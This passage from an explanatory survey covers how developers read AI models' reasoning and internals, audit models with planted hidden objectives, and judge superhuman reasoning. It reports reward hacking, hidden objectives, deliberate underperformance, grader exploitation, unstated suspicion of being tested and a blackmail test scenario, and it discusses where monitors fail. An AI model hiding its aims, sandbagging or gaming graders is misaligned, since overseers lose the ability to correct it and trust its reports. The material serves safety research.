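
The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that any of this will be enough. It predicts that monitoring chains of thought will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year the method will very likely fail at the job developers now give it. This may be too pessimistic about hard tasks, where monitors still caught Astra every time. The forecast is reasonable for tasks that a strong model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the range of those tasks has been growing faster than researchers expected.

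OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card gave no figure for that limit. The alternatives it mentions, such as reading activations, would have to work well enough to replace monitoring of the written reasoning.

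## Reading a model's internals: what current methods find and miss

Reasoning that a model doesn't write out still passes through its activations, so a developer that learns less from the text may be able to learn more from them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

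No current method can translate all the thousands of numbers in an activation, so each answers a narrower question.

### Linear probes

A linear probe answers a question that a researcher has chosen in advance, for example whether a model is saying something that it represents as false. The researcher collects activations from examples with known answers and fits one weight to each number in the activation. For a new activation h, the probe computes

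p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. Suppose the activation h has only three numbers (2, −1 and 0.5), the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, and b is −1. The total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into about 82%.

A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the model does in one pass, so checking every token is practical. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the mechanisms inside models, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

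A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably recover a patient's sex from a medical model's activations whether or not sex affected the diagnosis. A probe may also learn the wrong distinction. One trained to detect false statements may partly detect talk of money if most of the false statements in its training examples are about money. Training a probe also requires confirmed examples, which hardly exist for the things people fear most, such as a model's real long-term plan to deceive its developer.

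### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained to identify concepts in a model's activations without a predefined list. This is difficult because models represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. This is called superposition.

The autoencoder first converts an activation h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Its training minimises

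L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt version ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths of all the active features, multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.1, a description with a total feature strength of 4 and an error of 0.5 has a loss of 0.9. A more exact description with a total strength of 12 and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 1.3, so training favours the simpler one.

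Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. The labels are guesses, and the reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the features leave unexplained. A concept that rarely appears in the autoencoder's training data may get no feature, which is a serious weakness when the concept is a secret that only one model has. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data.

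### Circuit tracing

Features show what a model represents at one point. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find which features led to a particular answer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this. Each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so the circuits become unmanageably large. The paper instead uses transcoders, which are trained to imitate what part of a layer does to its input using sparse features.

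Researchers can draw the result as an attribution graph. The nodes are the features active on one prompt, and each arrow has a strength:

contribution of feature A to B = activity of A × effect on B of one more unit of A

If a feature for "ends in 91" has an activity of 3, and each unit of activity raises the score of the answer 491 by 0.4, the feature adds 1.2 to that score.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used such a graph to study how Claude Opus 4.6 handled a wrong tool result. Researchers at Anthropic gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph indicated that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before calling the tool, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result.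 This evidence suggests that the model relied on its own arithmetic and then failed to report the disagreement, which is a milder fault than a plan to deceive.

An attribution graph covers one answer to one prompt and describes a simplified replacement for the model, so it misses parts of the real computation. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

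### Steering

Steering tests whether a representation affects what a model does. Researchers find a direction v, often by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, and add it while the model is running:

h → h + αv

The number α is the strength of the intervention. If the intervention changes behaviour more than a random direction of the same size does, the representation probably has some influence.

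Steering a model can correct a plausible guess about how its internal representations affect its behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic steered that model towards various emotions. Steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them, which few people would have predicted from the labels. Steering also produced the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected a test. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique worked better in that case than more complex ones.

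A successful push shows what a representation can do, which may differ from what it normally does. If α, the strength of the push, is too large, the model's text becomes incoherent, and if the push has no effect, the researchers may have picked the wrong layer.

### Translating activations into words

The newest methods produce words directly. The earliest of these, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), it shows only the next token the model will write.

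Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which allows for what the skipped layers would have done. The researchers run a thousand texts through the model and measure how a small change at one layer alters the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They average the results into a matrix J for each layer and then compute

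scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into a probability for each token. The top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes exposed malicious tendencies the model had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The basic lens can only show concepts that fit into a single token, and it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce the noise by sorting activations into groups, fitting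 a separate matrix to each, and mostly discarding the groups that give poor results. Their version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about the model's activations in full sentences. They trained this copy, the oracle, on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said. To use it, a researcher inserts an activation into its prompt, as if it were a word, and asks a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Oracles matched or beat earlier methods on auditing benchmarks, including in situations unlike their training.

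Later work found several weaknesses in activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can leave an oracle unable to detect a concept that is still present in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When they asked one of their oracles about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared two sets of training questions by how often an oracle ranked a bad case above a good one, where guessing would score 0.5. Switching from the first set to the second raised the score for detecting reward hacking from 0.808 to 0.950, but lowered the average over five tests from 0.849 to 0.817.

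An oracle might also reconstruct the text the model was reading and draw its own conclusions from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends tests that text-only monitors do badly on. If a text-only monitor does as well as the oracle, the oracle may still help with research but adds nothing to monitoring.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem by training two copies of the model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average value of

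‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The idea is that a description from which one can recover the activation must contain much of what the activation contained.

The formula doesn't require readable English, and early versions sometimes drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another model had written. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% means doing no better than always guessing the average. To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

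They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of the line indicated that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited a few related words, then converted both versions back into activations and steered with the difference. The model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house" instead, though the method worked only about half the time.

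In another test, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but saw that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit contained no number for the model to repeat. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

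The method has already helped researchers solve one practical problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would have revealed the same problem.

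The descriptions also contain many false statements, and the rate did not fall with training. One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. The researchers could only check claims about the text the model had read, so nobody yet knows how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning, which is what an overseer most wants to know.

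Compute is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a million-token transcript would take about 500 million. A developer could run probes, which need much less compute, on everything and generate descriptions only for passages that look suspicious. But any passage the probes miss would then go undescribed.

### Reading latent reasoning

Designs that feed activations back into the model instead of writing text leave a chain of activations where a chain of thought would have been. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes each step as

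e(t+1) = g(h(t))

The final activation h at one step becomes the input e at the next, either unchanged or after a learned transformation g. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to producing tokens.

Researchers can compare a model's activations with a written solution to the same problem. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) does this with probes, then alters the activations to test whether the output changes predictably. This test is essential because an activation may resemble a written step without playing the same role in producing the output.

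Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, intervened on individual steps of latent reasoning. They found that the steps play different roles, and that a step can affect distant steps more directly than neighbouring ones. The output also began to favour an answer well before the internal representation settled on one, so a monitor that reads an early step could mistake a tentative answer for a settled one. It is encouraging that latent reasoning can be studied by experiment, but the models are research designs, and reading a sum is much easier than reading a long plan.

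### Audits of models with planted secrets

To test whether these methods would expose a dangerous model, researchers train a model to hide something and ask others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the model's hidden aim was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that rates answers during training, by exploiting its mistakes. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 such mistakes. According to the documents, the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with added chocolate and to answers that didn't advise people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes while concealing its reason for doing so.

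Four teams investigated a model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This shows that access helps, but not necessarily that interpretability does, because the successful teams could also search the training documents that described the objective.

Later versions of the experiment used AI agents as auditors. In 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a single agent found the root cause about 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and that combining many investigations raised this to 42%. Their agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the documents.

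Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that advantage. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected the chocolate to the reward model.

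The result depended on reading the right layer. Just before the middle of the model, the descriptions mentioned the reward model and sometimes the Oxford study. Two thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. A much simpler approach also sometimes worked best. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents found the study almost immediately, and interpretability gave them no further benefit.

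UK AISI tested ten methods in an auditing game that it published in December 2025. One team produced five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Behavioural tests failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Methods that read the models' internals looked more promising but were also unreliable. Training a model on a single correct answer consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Developers can still use such training to remove deliberate underperformance, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

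### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

In practice, developers have used internals most to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They read descriptions of the model's internals at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. As a baseline, they applied the same method to 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests.

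On ten of the 16 evaluations the rate was above 5%, and on seven of those ten the model had written nothing about being tested. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thinking it was being tested. So the method tracks something real, but it cannot give the true rate. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method detected less suspicion than the model's written reasoning showed, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

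Anthropic has since reported similar measurements for other models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internals showed unstated suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's suspicion of tests and thoughts about grading were significant and "not always verbalized". It also found that the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they broke the rules. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same card, reports that in coding tasks that made it tempting to trick the grader, about 24% of training runs showed hidden awareness of grading, and in about 6% the model was actively exploiting it.

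These checks can reveal suspicion that a model leaves out of its text. But a model's real beliefs can't be observed, so nobody knows how many cases the checks miss. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to get around this with a model built to suspect it is being evaluated without saying so. The researchers ask activation oracles, at three depths of the model, whether it believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". They then repeat the question with the two options swapped, in case the oracles tend to pick whichever comes last.

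### Whether models can report their own internals

Asking the model about its internal state would be much easier. In an experiment Lindsey published in 2025, researchers added the representation of a concept, such as a particular word, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to do so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the answer, so some of its reports did depend on its internal state. But a 20% success rate is too low for an overseer to rely on such reports.

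Models also describe their own methods wrongly. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it repeated the explanation people usually give, that it had added the digits and carried the one. An attribution graph showed that one part of the model had estimated the answer while another had worked out the last digit.

The Jacobian lens paper may explain why models can report some things and not others. The representations it finds are only a small share of what a model computes. Suppressing them left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning. If this holds generally, what a model can put into words includes much of its deliberate reasoning, which is the part an overseer cares about most.

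The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This supports the idea that models use the same representations for reporting and for reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model will report honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer reading a model's activations to questioning it, partly because a deceptive model could lie and partly because a question can prompt it to draw conclusions it had not reached at the time.

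### The dispute over reliability

A deceptive system can produce whatever text people want to read, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Many researchers therefore concluded that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, a view Amodei's 2025 essay helped popularise. Nanda once held this view but later argued against it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025).

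Nanda objects that people hold tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability. Because of superposition and the errors in every current tool, researchers can't draw confident conclusions about a model's internals, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda therefore expects neither approach to be highly reliable against superintelligence, where high reliability means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability would be one of several imperfect defences, useful mainly because its errors may differ from those of the others. Nanda also writes that it is easier to show that a model is misaligned than that it isn't, and that failure to demonstrate misalignment "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

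Google DeepMind's team acted on this view in December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems whose solutions it can test on today's systems. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail. With Lindsey's announcement a year later, the other best-known interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, though it still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

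Other researchers still want a complete explanation of how a model works, because practical tools tend to find only what someone thought to look for. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, have trained small models in which most weights are zero, which makes the circuits for a given task much smaller and easier to follow. These models are far more expensive to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so companies probably won't build their leading systems this way.

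The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano runs, takes a more mathematical approach. It is looking for algorithms that predict a network's behaviour from its weights, without relying on a human to understand each part. Suppose a model would sabotage its owner on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input, but an analysis of the weights might still estimate the risk. This would answer Nanda's point about absence, because it would cover untested inputs. Christiano calls the project "a bank shot" and gives it a 5 or 10% chance of succeeding in a way that changes the field, but he still thinks it is probably the most promising option for the effort involved.

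The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Christiano's odds are compatible with Nanda's pessimism, and Nanda admits he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. For now, audit results favour Nanda's position. The methods have found planted secrets and unspoken suspicion, but no experiment has shown that a model is safe when they find nothing.

### What a clean audit is worth

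Developers have to draw some conclusion when an audit finds nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the company's alignment assessment and experience with earlier models among several reasons to think that its models are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than Anthropic believes.

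How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how many hidden objectives the audit would have caught. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind have a hidden objective, and that an audit finds 70% of these cases and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective. The audit catches 70 of them and clears the other 30 along with the 900 harmless models. So 30 of the 930 cleared models have a hidden objective, which is about 3.2%. With a prior chance p and a detection rate d, the general formula is

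chance after a clean audit = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The audit has cut the risk by about two thirds. But researchers can measure the 70% figure only on models whose secrets they already know, mostly weaker models with secrets that people planted. Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. A superhuman system might also recognise the audit, or represent its own aim in a form that the tools cannot translate into words.

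| Detection rate on the stronger model | Hidden objectives missed, out of 100 | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 40% | 60 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 0% | 100 | 10% |

If the detection rate falls to 10%, the clean result barely changes the estimated risk, even though the auditors' report would look the same. An auditor who thinks 70% and 10% are equally likely should use the average, 40%, which puts the remaining risk at about 6.3%.

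Repeating the audit reduces the risk much less when the detection rate is uncertain. If the rate were 70%, and a second audit made its mistakes independently of the first, only 9 of the 100 hidden objectives would escape both, and the risk would fall to about 1%. But if the rate may be only 10%, it may be 10% for both audits. On average, about 45 of the 100 would escape both, and the risk after two clean results would still be 4.8%. A method that fails for different reasons would help more than a second run of the same one, which is also why Nanda wants a varied set of defences.

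The calculation also favors the audit by assuming no false alarms. If the audit wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless models, it would raise 45 false alarms alongside the 70 correct ones, and a company in a hurry might start to dismiss the audit's warnings. The risk after a clean audit would barely change, at 3.4%.

Auditors can reduce the uncertainty by planting objectives in a copy of the strongest model and measuring the detection rate again. This would show whether the tools still work on a model of that size. It would be weaker evidence about an objective the model developed on its own, since nobody would know what that objective looks like inside the model or how well the model can hide it.

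## When humans can read the reasoning but cannot judge it

Suppose a superhuman system writes out all its reasoning, people can follow every word, and the text faithfully reflects how the system reached its answer. An overseer would still have to find out whether the system is trying to deceive anyone, whether its reasoning is correct, and whether its goal is good.

### An honest adviser and a million steps

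Suppose a health ministry asks such a system how to end malaria. The system recommends releasing genetically modified mosquitoes to wipe out the species that carry the disease. Nobody could undo the release. The system gives its reasons in a million steps of plain English, covering genetics, ecology, economics and many other fields.

The ministry's staff read the text and find no sign that the adviser is hiding anything or trying to manipulate them. Because the text is faithful, this rules out deception and deliberate sabotage, which is very useful.

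But an honest adviser can still be wrong, and in a text this long even a tiny error rate matters. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that the text contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The main difficulty is recognising a mistake, rather than finding time to read all the reasoning. At 30 seconds a step, 50 people could read it in about a month, but there may be no ecologist who can confirm a superhuman adviser's claims about, say, how bats would cope without the mosquitoes. Spot checks help little, because if only one step is faulty, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including it. And if the adviser overlooked a consequence altogether, there is no faulty step to find.

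Even if every step is correct and nothing is missing, the reasoning shows only that the release would achieve the adviser's goal, such as the largest possible reduction in deaths over the next fifty years. People can reasonably object to that goal. Some think it is wrong to exterminate a species, and others would want the affected countries to decide. Such objections don't require superhuman ability, so people are better placed to judge the goal than the ecology. Still, a goal that sounds unobjectionable in one sentence can have implications that nobody foresaw, and a superhuman system may be the first to act on them.

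### Eliciting latent knowledge

The thought experiment assumes the adviser is honest, but developers would have to train it to be. The obvious way is to reward answers that people judge to be true. When people cannot tell what is true, this may teach a system to say whatever they would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not report.

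Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery:

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People say which predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good, and carries them out.

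Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some would protect the diamond, but others would let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. More cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan could get around them too.

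Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train it on simple situations in which people know what happened, and hope that it stays accurate in complicated ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

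| Situation | Diamond in the video? | Diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with a faked video | Yes | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can give reliable answers only for situations like those in the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so training on those answers cannot favour the direct translator. If people make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The human simulator may also have no plan to deceive, so a monitor that looks for deceptive intentions might find none.

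Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail. They found such a case for each of their ideas for better training data:

- **Let a person run the vault.** Someone who invents a trick knows the right answer even when it fools other people. But a reporter could learn to imitate a person who checks for every trick that people could invent. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows.
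- **Use AI assistants to improve human understanding first.** Even if the assistants were honest, training might acquire knowledge much more cheaply than anyone could explain it. A future model might predict how proteins fold, for example, while a model that could also explain why would cost far more to train.
- **Search for the picture of the world that would help people predict best.** The best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people could not use it to answer the question they care about.

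This standard is severe because a single conceivable failure, however unlikely, rules out a method. Christiano and colleagues admit it is not obvious which reporter real training would produce. They defend the standard by arguing that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another.

### What researchers have solved since 2021

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. Five years later, no known training method is sure to produce the direct translator. The page for EleutherAI's follow-up project, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes the core difficulty as the lack of a surefire way to recover what models know and people don't. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting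 people control a superintelligence.

Researchers can, however, sometimes recover a secret that they planted in a model. This is real progress, because the problem was mainly theoretical in 2021, but in those experiments someone already knows the answer. Activation oracles closely resemble the reporter in the vault example, because researchers train them on questions with known answers and hope that they stay accurate on questions without known answers.

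An experiment from August 2026 gives reason for caution about that hope. According to MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues took two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines, and trained an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but caught the other one. The pattern recurred in 20 models with secret words. Perhaps an oracle doesn't detect a quirk as unusual when it has the same quirk. These quirks were crude and harmless. Detecting a superhuman system's knowledge of an undetectable theft would be much harder, and no one could check the oracle's answers.

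### Teaching chess grandmasters what a machine knows

Even an accurate report may be hard to use. People who know chess notation can read the moves a superhuman chess program plans to make, but often cannot see why they are good. Researchers could use AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, to measure how well people can learn to understand such moves.

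Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that underlie its plans. They kept those that carried information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's best chess players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The grandmasters first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied the lines of play AlphaZero chose, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

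All four improved. One went from solving 0 of 12 puzzles to solving 5, two others went from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, and the fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the numbers are small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, the natural developing move. The detour was worthwhile because the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the enemy king, which in one line of play made a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and solved two of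 four afterwards.

The players did not grasp another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces over captured material. A grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because of a reply that AlphaZero had already evaluated as a mistake. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because familiar strategies seemed safer.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge exceeds what people know but is still within their grasp. This is encouraging, but the concepts they tested had been selected for being teachable. The study also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning, but the malaria adviser would have no comparable record of ending diseases by eliminating species. The players also learned to find AlphaZero's good moves, while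 an overseer most needs to be able to spot bad ones.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer could train a model to write in a way that makes its errors easier to catch, instead of teaching people to keep up. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" to mean that reasoning is clear and easy to check, which is a stricter standard than having words and steps a reader can follow.

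Their method trains three kinds of model in repeated rounds. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect ones that fool it. The verifier then learns from both provers' solutions. As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier.

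The same people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The method can therefore teach a model to write convincing mistakes as well as checkable truths, and someone reading a single solution doesn't know which it is. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier. Using it for the malaria adviser would mean hoping that what the model learned on problems people can mark carries over to problems they can't, and the same assumption may fail in the vault.

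A related 2026 method from Anwar and colleagues aims to make reasoning more informative, but it rewards a model for showing what it will do rather than for making its errors easy to find.

### Judging research proposals

AI safety research already poses this difficulty, since no one can look up whether a proposed project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals, because developers may want AI to take over much of this work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. The tested models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

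The researchers could read every word of the proposals, which were in their own field, but they still often disagreed. At first they agreed 53% of the time. After they discussed their differences in pairs, agreement reached 68%, counting only strong preferences. Some disagreements disappeared because one person had misread a proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Even on these clear cases, they estimate that researchers agree with the chosen answer only 77% of the time.

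In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so that score may be little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

A commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered view, and estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might well raise both scores. The more serious limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed, so a superhuman judge would lose points for pointing out flaws the experts had missed. There is no reason to think that today's models are in that position, but the test could not identify a later model that was.

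### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the strongest example of a field in which people can verify work they are unable to judge. The most popular tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which an author writes both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author might write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and the kernel would confirm that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

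Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter whether a proof's author is a careful mathematician, an honest AI or a dishonest one. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

Until recently, writing proofs in such detail took a great deal of work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 an Anthropic model produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), the proof completed a well-known list of 100 theorems that mathematicians had been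 working through for 20 years.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is larger still. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades in thousands of journal pages. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a version of the proof written with AI agents that runs to 43.1 million lines. They also found an issue in one published argument and worked around it. No human will ever read all of this code, and nobody needs to, because a good checker is better than readable reasoning for establishing that a proof is correct.

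The method also works for some software. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes in a talk of the same name how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved the new version correct for every possible input.

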